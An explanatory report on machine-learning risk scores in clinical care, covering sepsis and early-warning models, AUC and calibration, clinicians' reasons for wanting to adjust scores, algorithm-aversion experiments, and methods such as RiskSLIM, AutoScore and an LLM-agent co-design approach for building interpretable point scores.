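# Explainable machine-learning risk scores in clinical practice: why clinicians ask to adjust them and what explanations offer

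## What is a machine-learning risk score, and what makes one explainable?

A risk score is a number that estimates how likely a patient is to have a particular outcome within a set time, such as sepsis in the next day or death within a year. A model computes the number from facts about the patient. For some scores, a committee of doctors decided how much weight to give each fact, and a nurse can do the sum mentally. In a machine-learning risk score, an algorithm calculates the weights from past patients' records. Hospitals run these scores inside the electronic health record, the software that holds each patient's notes, test results and prescriptions.

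### From patient records to an alert

Developers build a score from past patient records, a list of features and a labelled outcome. A feature is one input to the model, such as age or blood lactate (a chemical that rises when tissues run short of oxygen). The labelled outcome is whether each past patient got the condition. The algorithm then searches for the combination of features that best separates patients who got the condition from those who did not.

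The Epic Sepsis Model is among the most widely used machine-learning risk scores. It is meant to give hospitals early warning of sepsis, which is organ failure caused by an infection and kills quickly. Epic Systems, which sells record software to hospitals, released the second version in 2022. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, according to company figures reported in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, trained the model on about 250,000 of its own hospital visits. The features included age, diagnoses, laboratory values, vital signs, nursing assessments and drugs given. Every 15 minutes the model produced a score from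 0 to 100 for each adult in the hospital.

The label deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. No single test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so researchers label cases by applying a rule to the records. Strictly, the model predicts whether a patient's record will fit that rule, and different rules give different counts. Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 sepsis cases in 198,494 visits under the rule that the model learned from, and 2,366 under the one that American hospitals use for quality reporting. The training rule requires a culture and antibiotics, so it leaves out any patient with sepsis whom nobody treated, as Wong and colleagues acknowledge.

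A score triggers an alert when it reaches a threshold set by the hospital. Dutta and colleagues ran the model without showing clinicians the scores and calculated that a threshold of 9 would have flagged 21% of visits and caught 82% of the sepsis cases, with a median of 3.4 hours' warning. Only 11% of the flagged patients would have had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about nine people to find each real case. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more patients with sepsis.

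The right threshold depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with a needless intervention. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A surgeon who performs the more extensive operation at any risk of 10% or above accepts up to nine unnecessary operations for each one that a cancer patient needed. That makes sense only if the benefit of the right operation is nine times the harm of the wrong one. Clinicians from different countries proposed thresholds from 5%, which means up to nineteen unnecessary operations per necessary one, to 40%, which means up to three for every two. By this reasoning, the threshold of 9 for sepsis is a poor guide to practice, because it was chosen as the point on a statistical curve that best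 balances cases caught against false alarms, without weighing the harms.

### Points at the bedside, trees in the record system

NEWS2, the second version of Britain's National Early Warning Score, is a points-based score, meaning it can be added up by hand from a few whole-number points. According to the Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017), an expert group chose six bedside measurements: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, level of consciousness and temperature. The group added 2 points for any patient on extra oxygen. It considered age but left it out because it was not convinced that an arbitrary weighting for older patients was necessary.

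An invented patient breathes 22 times a minute, which scores 2 points on the college's *Chart 1* (2017), and has an oxygen saturation of 94% on room air (1 point). Her systolic pressure is 105 (1), her pulse 115 (2) and her temperature 38.5°C (1), and she is fully alert (0). Her total is 7, which NEWS2 places in a band without giving a percentage. On the college's *Chart 2* (2017), a total of 5 or 6 calls for an urgent response, and 7 or more for an urgent or emergency response from a team with critical-care skills. If doctors suspect sepsis, a total of 7 suggests a high risk of severe illness or death, according to *Evaluating risk* from NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England.

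The choice of threshold affects workload here too. In the original version, a 3 on any single measurement triggered the same response as a total score of 5. An analysis of a large patient dataset found that escalating care for single 3s would increase workload by 40% and detect only 3% more adverse outcomes, so the college downgraded that trigger.

Bedside scores are kept short because clinicians apply them under time pressure, with interruptions and incomplete information (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026). *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* defines a usable score as a handful of yes/no rules worth one point each, plus a cut-off. One of its scores, for deaths among people with cystic fibrosis, has four rules, three about lung function and one about days on intravenous antibiotics. A patient with two or more points is classed as high risk.

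Epic's sepsis model is too large to fit on a card. It is a gradient-boosted tree model, a sum of many small decision trees. Each tree sorts patients by yes/no questions, such as whether lactate is above 2 or the pulse is above 110, and assigns a number to each resulting group. Training starts from one baseline prediction for all patients. The algorithm measures how far the prediction is from each past patient's actual outcome, fits a small tree to these errors and adds a fraction of the tree's output to the prediction. It repeats this step, often hundreds of times. For a new patient, the software adds up the numbers from every tree. Because a tree can use pulse only for patients with a raised lactate, the same pulse can count for more in one patient than in another, which is not possible in a points table. Neural networks, which pass the features through layers of weighted sums, are at least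 as hard to follow by eye.

### Log-odds, AUC and calibration

Many risk models add up their features' contributions in log-odds, because adding probabilities can give a risk above 100%, as it would for a patient with two features worth 60 percentage points each. If the risk is p, the odds are p/(1−p), and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. A risk of 50% has odds of 1 and log-odds of 0. A risk of 20% has odds of 0.25 and log-odds of about −1.4, and a risk of 80% has odds of 4 and log-odds of about +1.4. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back to a risk.

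An invented score for sepsis within 24 hours shows the arithmetic:

log-odds = −3.0 + 1.2 (raised lactate) + 0.9 (low blood pressure) + 0.7 (age over 70) + 0.5 (fast pulse)

Each term counts only if the patient has that feature. A patient with none of them has a score of −3.0, a risk of about 5%. A patient with every feature except low blood pressure has −3.0 + 1.2 + 0.7 + 0.5 = −0.6, a risk of about 35%. The lactate term adds 1.2 to the log-odds of every patient it applies to, but the change in risk depends on the patient's other features. It raises the risk from 5% to 14% for a patient with no other feature, and from 14% to 35% for a patient over 70 with a fast pulse.

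Here are five invented patients with their scores and what happened to them.

| Patient | Features present | Log-odds | Risk | Developed sepsis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all four | +0.3 | 57% | yes |
| B | all but low blood pressure | −0.6 | 35% | no |
| C | raised lactate only | −1.8 | 14% | yes |
| D | low blood pressure only | −2.1 | 11% | no |
| E | none | −3.0 | 5% | no |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Of the five patients, A and C developed sepsis and B, D and E did not, which makes six pairs of one patient with sepsis and one without. The model ranks A above B, D and E, and C above D and E but below B. Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.83.

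*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) compared six scores for clinical deterioration across 362,926 hospital encounters. A machine-learning score called eCARTv5 came first with an AUC of 0.895. The original NEWS, which anyone can add up by hand, came second with 0.831. For every hundred pairs of one patient who deteriorated and one who did not, eCARTv5 ranked the deteriorating patient higher about six more times than NEWS did.

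AUC depends only on the order of the patients' risks. If every risk in the table were divided by ten, the AUC would still be 0.83, but patient A's risk would fall below 6% and an alert set at 20% would never fire. Van Calster and colleagues make the same point about their ovarian tumour model. If every probability were divided by 100, the AUC would not change, but surgeons would advise even a woman at extreme risk against the operation she needs.

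Checking a score's calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed risk, reveals this fault. If a score is well calibrated, about 20% of patients who score 20% have the outcome. About 35 of every 100 patients with B's score should develop sepsis. If only 12 do, the score overstates their risk almost threefold, even if it ranks patients well.

A model that ranks patients well can still lead to overtreatment if it is poorly calibrated. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, cite a test on 2 million British patients of two models for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk. At the traditional 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while the well-calibrated QRISK2 would have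 selected 110. A health service that chose by AUC alone would therefore have treated nearly twice as many men because of the overestimate. Systematic reviews nonetheless find that researchers check calibration far less often than ranking.

The Epic model had an AUC of 0.89 at Mass General Brigham, but a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk there either. At every threshold, at most half of the flagged patients had sepsis. Wong and colleagues studied four health systems, each of which had tuned the model to its own data. The threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A clinician who reads the score as a percentage will be misled by a different amount in each hospital. The nine-to-one reasoning about thresholds also fails here because it needs a real probability.

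### Interpretable models and post hoc explanations

A doctor who sees a 35% risk for a patient may reasonably ask where the number came from. With the invented score, she can see the answer in the formula. A model is interpretable if a person can read its whole calculation. The invented score and NEWS2 are both interpretable, and so is a generalized additive model, which adds up one curve per feature.

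In *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, Georgantas and Richiardi (2026) write of such a score that "the explanation is the model itself". Their method also uses boosting, but each tree splits only once, on one feature, so the hundreds of trees can be combined into a short table of points. In their table for hospital admission with heart failure, smoking adds 1.1 points and an age of 70 or more adds 1.6. A cardiologist can see and dispute either number. The tables performed nearly as well as XGBoost, a standard boosted-tree program, with AUCs 0.003 to 0.025 lower on four yes/no prediction tasks, three of them medical. These were compact research datasets, though, and live hospital records are messier.

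People may be able to read a model but not use it unaided. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues give the example of a term such as 0.41 × age, which is transparent but no help to someone without a calculator.

Nobody can read hundreds of full-sized trees this way. For those models and for neural networks, developers use post hoc explanations, which a second method produces after training to explain the model's output. The most common method, SHAP, assigns each feature a share of one patient's prediction. Because the explanation is separate from the model, it can misdescribe the model, a risk that does not arise when people can see the calculation itself.

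An explanation can cover a whole model or a single prediction. A whole-model explanation describes how the model treats patients in general, for instance which features carry the most weight. An explanation of one prediction accounts for a single patient's number. In the invented score, the whole-model explanation is the list of weights, where low blood pressure has the second largest. The explanation of the 35% is the baseline plus the terms that applied to that patient (lactate, age and pulse), so low blood pressure adds nothing to it. A committee deciding whether to switch a model on needs the whole-model explanation, while a doctor treating one patient mostly wants to know about that patient.

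Either way, the explanation describes the model, though it is easy to mistake for an explanation of the illness. Georgantas and Richiardi warn that their points are contributions to a score and should not be read as causal effects. They expect that smoking would contribute fewer points if the model also included physical activity and social factors, because smoking is partly a proxy for them.

People can adjust a score at four points. During development, clinicians can influence the features, the label and the form of the model. Once the score is finished, someone can edit it, for example by changing the 0.7 for age over 70. A hospital can correct it for its own patients, perhaps by changing the baseline of −3.0. A clinician can also depart from it for one patient, as NICE suggests with NEWS2 when the patient's skin looks mottled or ashen.

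## Why do clinicians ask to adjust a risk score?

Clinicians who complain about a risk score say that it missed something about a patient, that it came too late, or that they will be blamed if it is wrong. They seldom ask for a different formula. Some complaints call for a change to the model, and others for freedom to depart from it for one patient. Many concern who receives the score, when, and what that person must then do. Most of the evidence comes from interviews with 14 to 34 people, often run by the team that built the tool. These interviews bring out clinicians' reasons but give little idea how common each reason is, and they do not test whether the clinician or the score was right.

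### What the score leaves out

TREWS, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System, is a machine-learning sepsis alert from Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. For *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022) interviewed 20 doctors and nurses who used it at a 285-bed community hospital. Several mentioned visible cues and other information that they pick up only by dealing with the patient in person. An emergency doctor said the system "can't help you with what it can't see". When these clinicians disagreed with an alert, they went by their own judgement. Their reason was private information, meaning information that the clinician has about the individual patient and the model lacks. Changing the model's weights would not supply it.

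Some of the information clinicians find missing from risk scores is already in the record, though. Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, showed 14 intensive-care doctors and nurses in Australia a prototype that warns up to eight hours before a patient's condition would set off the hospital's early warning score. Nine of them wanted information beyond vital signs and similar measurements, such as the patient's history and other illnesses. For children, the suggestions included the parents' concerns. Developers can add past diagnoses to the model as features, but parents' concerns seldom reach the record in a form that a model can use, so the clinician has to weigh them.

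Clinicians may also object to a single number because it doesn't show how a patient's condition has changed over time. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool developed over six years with kidney specialists and obstetricians in China. In early interviews, clinicians rejected static risk scores because they lacked the "narrative context" of how an illness had progressed. The developers had been considering tree-based models but switched to a neural network that processes a patient's visits in sequence and can plot the risk at each one.

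Clinicians may ask for changes to a score even when it matches their own judgement. In *Integrating machine learning predictions for perioperative risk management*, Abraham, Bartek and colleagues (2023) showed 17 surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and critical-care doctors a model's estimates for five complications of surgery, including kidney injury and delirium. The estimates matched the clinicians' own rankings, but the clinicians asked to see which risks they could reduce and how, and asked for more facts about the patient, such as the type of operation. They wanted help deciding what to do next, which a more accurate score would not have given them.

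### Suspected faults in the model

An emergency doctor at a hospital using TREWS wanted to know which patients the developers had used to build and test the model, and "whether that group looks like the patients that I'm treating". This concern is about the model, but the hospital can act on it without waiting for a new model. Henry and colleagues report that TREWS users valued being able to have the alert's sensitivity set to suit their own patients.

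Heart specialists raised the same doubt in the longest of these studies, *A multi-site study of clinician perspectives* (Dexter, Kostick-Quenet and Blumenthal-Barby, 2025), which followed the HeartMate 3 Risk Score from 2020 to 2024. The score estimates how likely a patient with advanced heart failure is to survive one and two years, with and without an LVAD, an implanted pump that helps the heart. The researchers held 76 interviews with 20 cardiologists and 14 nurse coordinators from six American centres. One cardiologist doubted that a dataset growing by only a few thousand patients a year could yield better predictions than a clinical trial. Another wanted regular updates because drug treatment for heart failure had changed radically in five or six years. The first cardiologist also pointed to accidents during the operation, such as an injury to the heart, that no calculator could allow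 for. Such accidents limit any forecast, but they give no reason to adjust one, because the doctor cannot foresee them either.

The changes these cardiologists obtained affected how the score was displayed, which may influence a patient's choice even though the prediction stays the same. At their suggestion, the developers showed the chance of survival instead of the chance of death, and put the estimate without the pump first so that patients could see the gain from having it. Some cardiologists wanted red, yellow and green risk bands, while others feared that red would frighten patients. Many believed that doctors outside their specialty overstate the pump's dangers, and they wanted the score to correct that impression. The researchers, who work in medical ethics, accepted that a slightly positive slant might be justifiable to offset it.

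After several months of use, most of the doctors called the score accurate, though a published validation study alone had not persuaded them. Dexter and colleagues attribute the change to that study combined with endorsement from respected peers, the doctors' own experience with the tool, and each centre's freedom to fit the score into its own routine. The doubts faded without any correction to the formula, which suggests that some of them came from unfamiliarity. However, the setting was favourable, because the centres had already worked with the researchers, two of whom belonged to the group that developed the tool.

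Sometimes a model's output contradicts what clinicians know about the body. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) watched 24 intensive-care clinicians work through real sepsis cases with the AI Clinician, a model that recommends treatment instead of estimating risk. It sorts patients into 750 states by vital signs and laboratory values. For each state, it recommends whichever of 25 combinations of intravenous fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) has the best estimated outcome. All patients in a state get the same advice, even if they differ in other ways, and clinicians objected to advice to give vasopressors to a patient whose blood pressure was not low. Many adjusted the recommendation for the patient by following one part and changing or delaying another, which the researchers call negotiation.

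A risk score can disagree with how a patient looks without being wrong. At Duke University Hospital in North Carolina, a neural network called Sepsis Watch estimates every hour how likely each emergency patient is to meet the criteria for sepsis within four hours. Nurses from the hospital's rapid response team phone the emergency doctor about patients at high risk. For *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*, Sandhu, Lin and colleagues (2020) interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency doctors. Doctors would ask why the system rated a patient as high risk when the patient did not look septic. One nurse's answer was that the whole purpose is to catch patients while their vital signs are still stable. A score that flagged only people who already looked ill would be of little use to an experienced doctor, so some disagreement is to be expected.

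The doctors at Duke complained more specifically that the model gave too much weight to blood cultures, which are tests for bacteria in the blood. One said that Sepsis Watch would call, without fail, an hour after a doctor ordered a culture. A doctor who orders a culture already suspects an infection, so if the model relies heavily on the order, it is partly predicting that suspicion. Sandhu and colleagues recorded the complaint as the doctors' impression and did not test it against the model.

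*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 commentary, states that the Epic Sepsis Model reportedly identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. This fell to 63% when evaluators used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53% with only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture. The commentary concludes that the model had learned clinicians' suspicion instead of physiology. The outcome label can introduce the same problem. Epic's training rule does this by leaving out untreated patients, and a label taken from billing codes would record what the hospital charged for. Clinicians cannot fix this by adjusting scores for individual patients, so developers have to change the features or the label.

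### When the number arrives and who answers for it

Emergency doctors at Duke disliked calls about patients they were already treating, because the calls interrupted them and gave them no new information. They said the best time to call is after the doctor has examined the patient but before she has diagnosed sepsis or ordered the full treatment, though it is hard to time a call that precisely. In response, the team changed the workflow so that nurses no longer had to phone if the doctor had clearly ruled out sepsis or started treatment.

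Clinicians may also want an alert to come later. Doctors at the TREWS hospital wanted to confirm an alert by examining the patient, so the developers delayed each one until the record showed a sign of organ dysfunction. Henry and colleagues think this probably helped the doctors trust and accept the system. The delay also gives up some of the warning time that an early alert is meant to provide. Nurses at Duke sometimes chose to wait for more information before phoning about a high-risk patient, although the model already predicted well within the first hour of a visit.

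Some of the resistance comes from fear of blame. In the first weeks of Sepsis Watch, doctors asked the nurses whether the calls had to do with lawsuits. They worried that a patient might sue for malpractice if they decided against treatment and the patient then developed sepsis. Several TREWS users feared that regulators would use such systems to standardise care even where the clinician disagreed, and that patients would suffer from overtreatment. In the heart-pump study, a nurse coordinator declined to give patients their survival estimates because she or he saw this as the primary team's job, which halted the tool at that centre. A better model would not have resolved these concerns about responsibility.

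Clinicians may ask to adjust a score to protect their reputation as well as to limit their liability. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic theory of workers who know that others are judging their skill. Skilled workers have good information of their own and disagree with the algorithm more often, so others take disagreement as a sign of skill. Workers therefore override the algorithm even when their own information is less accurate. The theory could apply to a consultant on a ward round, but it describes workers in general, and the paper has no data on doctors.

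### Experiments on slight control

People may also want to adjust a score for reasons that have little to do with its faults. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three experiments on how people tend to abandon an algorithm once they learn that it makes mistakes, even if it makes fewer than they do. In the first, 288 people in a university laboratory used nine facts about each of 20 real high-school students to estimate how the students had ranked on a maths test. The researchers told everyone that a statistical model using the same facts was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Accurate forecasts earned a bonus of up to $5.

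Participants chose at the start between using the model's forecasts and their own. Only 32% chose the model if they had to use its forecasts unchanged, compared with 76% if they could move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles and 73% if they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts.

The second experiment tested how little control would do, with 816 online participants.

| Permitted change to each forecast | Share choosing the model |
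|---|---|
| none | 47% |
| up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

Letting people adjust the forecasts by up to 2 percentiles worked about as well as letting them adjust by up to 10. Those allowed 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average, and even the full 2 could not correct an average error of 17.5 percentiles. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the result but did not much care how much.

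The third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether the preference persists after people see forecasting errors. Participants made ten forecasts, learned how far off these had been, and chose a method for ten more. In every group, more than 80% kept using the model in some form. Among those who had been able to change its forecasts, 30% now chose to accept them unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had not. The two groups are not fully comparable, because the second had made no forecasts of their own and so had not seen their own errors. In a separate study, the researchers found that allowing small changes raised the uptake of another person's forecasts (from 21% to 41%) about as much as the algorithm's (from 46% to 69%), so the preference for control seems to extend to advice in general.

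Later experiments support the main result, some more strongly than others. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, had 280 online participants predict hourly bicycle rentals. Permission to change the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles again made people significantly more willing to choose the model, but showing them how it worked had no significant effect. In an experiment with 292 people, Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, offered a choice between recommendations from an algorithm and from an equally accurate person. People chose the algorithm 66% of the time, and the option to adjust its recommendations added only 7 percentage points. Logg, Minson and Moore found in six experiments that lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm, so aversion is not universal.

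Nobody appears to have repeated the modification experiment with clinicians, although Dietvorst and colleagues suggested studying professional forecasters next. The nearest evidence is *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, in which general practitioners often revised their estimates of cancer risk after seeing an algorithm's. They generally viewed such algorithms favourably, but the study did not test whether letting them alter the algorithm's estimate would have made a difference. It is unclear whether being allowed to adjust a score by two points would satisfy doctors, who are responsible for patients, whereas online participants risk losing only a small bonus.

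### Control and accuracy

Wanting control over a model does not show that the changes improve its predictions. In the first two experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could adjust the model made better forecasts than those who could not, but only because more of them used it. In the third, where everyone had to start from the model in the first round, people who could change its forecasts freely did significantly worse than people who could not change them, and those with a 10-percentile limit did about as well as the unadjusted model. The researchers accept this loss of accuracy because they consider an algorithm that people use and slightly worsen better than one they ignore.

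Participants in Sele and Chugunova's experiment were less likely to adjust the least accurate recommendations, where a correction would have helped most. Adjustment made people use the algorithm more but made their final decisions less accurate. Bohlen and colleagues also found that most departures from their model increased the error. Still, 68 of their 280 participants did better than the model, and 67 of those 68 had seen its predictions.

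These results do not carry over directly to a hospital. The participants who predicted test scores and bicycle rentals had the same facts as the model, so they could add only their own judgement. Dietvorst and colleagues say that large adjustments may improve accuracy when the forecaster has important information that the algorithm lacks. The emergency doctor at the TREWS hospital said the bedside provides such information. But having this information does not guarantee that clinicians will use it well. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial called Perioperative ORACLE in which access to machine-learning predictions did not improve clinicians' performance, because they stuck close to their own estimates. The trial did not test letting clinicians change the predictions.

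Meeting clinicians' requests does not guarantee better decisions. When Zhu and colleagues tested their redesigned tool with 16 clinicians, the clinicians were more confident and found the work less taxing, but their diagnoses were about as accurate as without it.

Some complaints about a risk score are easier to check than others. If clinicians think a score gives blood cultures too much weight, developers can refit the model without them and compare the two versions on later patients. A hospital that doubts whether a score suits its population can check the score's calibration on its own patients. An adjustment for one patient is harder to judge, because the clinician has to record her own estimate before the outcome is known, and researchers need many such estimates to tell skill from luck. The interview studies collected clinicians' reasons for wanting adjustments but no such estimates.

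## How can clinicians shape a score while it is being built?

Clinicians have the most say over a score before it is fitted to data. They can then help decide which outcome it predicts, which features it uses, how many items it has, where the cut-offs fall (the values at which a measurement starts to add points), and whether a feature may raise or lower the risk. After training, changing any of these means refitting the model or editing it by hand.

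### Points from panels and from algorithms

For some scores, experts chose both the features and the points. A panel did this for CHADS2, which estimates the yearly stroke risk of people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat (Ustun and Rudin, 2016, *Learning Optimized Risk Scores*). The score gives 1 point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and an age of 75 or more, and 2 points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of 0 corresponds to a risk of 1.9%, and a total of 6 to 18.2%.

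Developers often instead fit a logistic regression, which finds a log-odds weight for each feature, and then round the weights to whole numbers. Rounding can distort a score. In the invented sepsis score, the weights of 1.2, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 would all become 1. A patient with all four features would then have log-odds of −3.0 + 4 = +1.0 and a risk of 73% instead of 57%, and a fast pulse would count as much as a raised lactate. If such a score performs badly, the developer cannot tell whether the rounding or the clinicians' requirements caused the problem.

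Ustun and Rudin's method, RiskSLIM, avoids rounding by searching directly for the best whole-number points. It looks for the points that make this quantity as small as possible:

average over patients of log(1 + e^(−y × score)) + C × (number of items)

The score here is the patient's log-odds of the outcome, and y is +1 for a patient who had the outcome and −1 for one who did not. A patient with a score of +3 adds about 3.05 to the sum if she did not have the outcome and only 0.05 if she did, so confident mistakes add the most. The second term adds a small penalty, C, for every item in the score. Clinicians' requirements are constraints that every solution must satisfy, for instance that the score has at most five items or that age never earns negative points.

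Checking every combination of points would take too long, so the algorithm replaces the curved error term with straight-line lower bounds, which are quick to compute, and keeps adding bounds where the approximation is poor. If it runs to the end, it proves that no other score obeying the same rules has a lower total on the training data. If a clinician insists on five items, the developer can compare the best five-item score with the best longer one to show how much the limit worsens the fit. The proof covers only the training data, so the developer still has to test both scores on new patients.

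When scores were limited to five items, RiskSLIM was compared with six methods that round regression coefficients. It had the best calibration on five of six public datasets and the best AUC on five of six. Only one dataset was medical, with 961 records of possible breast cancer. The others included data on poisonous mushrooms and junk email. Ustun and Rudin also worked with Massachusetts General Hospital, using RiskSLIM to build a score for seizures in intensive care.

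Later work made this kind of search faster and easier to control. *Interactivity and Transparency in Medical Risk Assessment with Supersparse Linear Integer Models* (2019) describes a web tool built on RiskSLIM that lets users limit the number of items and the range of points. *FasterRisk* (2022) replaces the exact search with an approximate one and produces a pool of scores that perform almost equally well. Clinicians could then choose the score that makes the most medical sense, with little loss of accuracy.

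### The outcome and the features

All these methods need a labelled outcome, and none can show whether it is the right one. *Human-AI co-design for clinical prediction models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that predicts kidney injury after general surgery. It counted any patient whose blood creatinine (a waste product that the kidneys clear) rose by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or by 50% within seven days. About three quarters of the cases that met this standard definition were stage 1, the mildest. A surgeon who worries mainly about patients needing dialysis might prefer a stricter label, which would probably lead to different features and points.

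Experts matter less for choosing features when the candidates are routine measurements and there are many patients. In *AutoScore*, Xie, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) built a score to predict death in hospital from 44,918 intensive-care stays in Boston. Their program trains a random forest, a set of decision trees each trained on a random part of the data, and ranks the features by how much they help the trees separate survivors from patients who died. It then adds features in that order and plots the AUC against the number of features. Xie and colleagues stopped at nine because adding more brought little improvement.

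The nine-feature score performed about as well as a logistic regression with all 24 features (AUC 0.780 against 0.778). A random forest with all 24 reached 0.809, which means the score ranked about three fewer pairs of patients in every hundred correctly. Doctors can remove features before the program ranks them, but the program reached this result without relying on their choice. The dataset lacked intubation and resuscitation, which Xie and colleagues name as probable predictors, so the program could not rank them.

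Staff also know how long a feature takes to collect, which patient records don't show. *CoAI* describes a method that picks features within a time budget. Its developers surveyed ambulance crews about these collection times. According to the crews, the features in an existing score for clotting failure after injury took 8 minutes to collect. In trauma and intensive-care data, the method predicted better than existing scores at every time budget tested.

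### Cut-offs and the direction of an effect

AutoScore divides each measurement into five bands at the 5th, 20th, 80th and 95th percentiles, so the middle band holds 60% of patients. A regression gives each band a weight. The program sets the lowest-risk band to zero, divides the other weights by the smallest one and rounds the results. Percentiles rarely fall on values that clinicians use, so a doctor can then move or merge the cut-offs, and the program recalculates the points. In the finished score, the temperature cut-offs are 36, 36.5, 37.5 and 38°C. A temperature between 36.5 and 37.5°C adds 0 points, and one below 36°C adds 12. Xie and colleagues compared the finished score with other models but not with the version before this adjustment, so the effect of changing the cut-offs is unknown. *A universal AutoScore framework to develop interpretable scoring systems* (Xie, Ning and colleagues,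 2023) later extended the method to other common types of outcome.

The boosted points tables of Georgantas and Richiardi also accept cut-offs from the user, such as the standard weight classes for body mass index. Training adds one split at a time, so it can ignore any cut-off that does not help. On the four yes/no prediction tasks, their tables averaged 17.0 rules, compared with 41.4 for AutoScore's, and had a higher AUC each time (0.743 against 0.720 on the largest health study, the UK Biobank). Clinicians can therefore suggest more cut-offs than a usable table could hold, and training can leave some out.

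*SHAPoint* (Meirman, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) compresses a full boosted-tree model into a points score. It uses SHAP to calculate how much each feature contributes to each prediction, then fits a small tree that predicts those contributions from that feature alone. The tree divides the feature's values into bands, and the average contribution in each band becomes its points. The method also adds columns of random numbers to the data and stops choosing features as soon as one of these columns ranks among the most important. On 70,000 public records of heart disease, a score with three features (systolic blood pressure, age and cholesterol) had an AUC of 0.784, compared with 0.799 for the full model.

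With this method, the developer can also fix the direction of an effect, for example by requiring that the predicted risk never falls as cholesterol rises. This prevents a quirk in the data from lowering the predicted risk for a worse result. The rule suits only features for which risk moves in one direction. In the AutoScore table, a heart rate of 62 to 72 adds no points, while slower and faster rates both add some, so a one-way rule would make that score worse.

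A language model can now supply some of the clinical knowledge too. In Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues' method, the model proposes rules, including ratios of two measurements and changes over time. A fixed program tests each rule on patient data and discards those that predict poorly or repeat another rule. Each remaining rule is worth one point, because adding terms such as +5 and −3 under time pressure can lead to mistakes. Across eight prediction tasks, the resulting checklists predicted as well as or better than scores built with earlier methods. But a rule that predicts well for the wrong reason would pass these statistical tests, so someone who knows how hospitals work has to notice it.

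### HACHI and the head-injury score

Feng and colleagues used a method called HACHI (Human+Agent Co-design for Healthcare Instruments) to build their kidney score and another for children with head injuries. An AI agent, a language model that can run statistical programs, searches patients' notes for useful features. After each round, a team of clinicians and data scientists at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) reviews the score and changes the agent's instructions, the data or the fitting procedure.

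In each round, the agent lists short phrases that describe each patient and fits a regression to find the phrases most associated with the outcome. It uses these phrases and its general medical knowledge to propose concepts, which are yes/no questions such as whether the note mentions that the patient has a history of smoking. The agent answers each question for every patient from the notes, fits a linear model to the answers, and measures the AUC on patients held back from the fitting. It then goes through the concepts one by one and replaces any it can improve on. Doctors can answer the questions themselves, so they don't need a language model to use the finished score.

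The head-injury score was meant to help emergency doctors decide which children need a CT scan, which can reveal a brain injury but exposes the child to radiation. The team consisted of a paediatric emergency doctor, a clinical data analyst and three data scientists. They used data on 400 children with a brain injury and 400 without from the Oakland and Mission Bay campuses of UCSF's children's hospital. They limited the score to five concepts because PECARN, the rule doctors most often use for this decision, is also short.

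The first round produced an AUC of 0.92, which surprised the team. One of the five concepts was a "brain bleed", which doctors usually discover from the scan that the score is meant to help them decide whether to order. This is data leakage, meaning that the features contain information clinicians will not have when they use the score. The team had tried to prevent it by keeping only notes written before the scan. However, many children had arrived from another hospital with a diagnosis or scan results already in their notes, and staff sometimes recorded results in notes timestamped before the scan.

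Another concept was whether the note mentioned the Glasgow Coma Scale, a rating of consciousness, regardless of the rating itself. A doctor may be more likely to write the rating down when she is already worried, so this resembles the complaint at Duke that Sepsis Watch reacted to orders for blood cultures. The team removed the affected children from the data and told the agent to use only questions about the patient. On the cleaned data, the first-round score had an AUC of 0.88.

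The second round reached an AUC of 0.90, but the team saw that a normal coma rating in a child of two or older now raised the predicted risk, with a weight of +1.50. Reversals like this can happen when features overlap, because a regression estimates each weight with the others held fixed. For the third round, the data scientists let the agent accept a concept only if its weight had the sign that the language model predicted on medical grounds. The AUC stayed at 0.90 with the more sensible weights.

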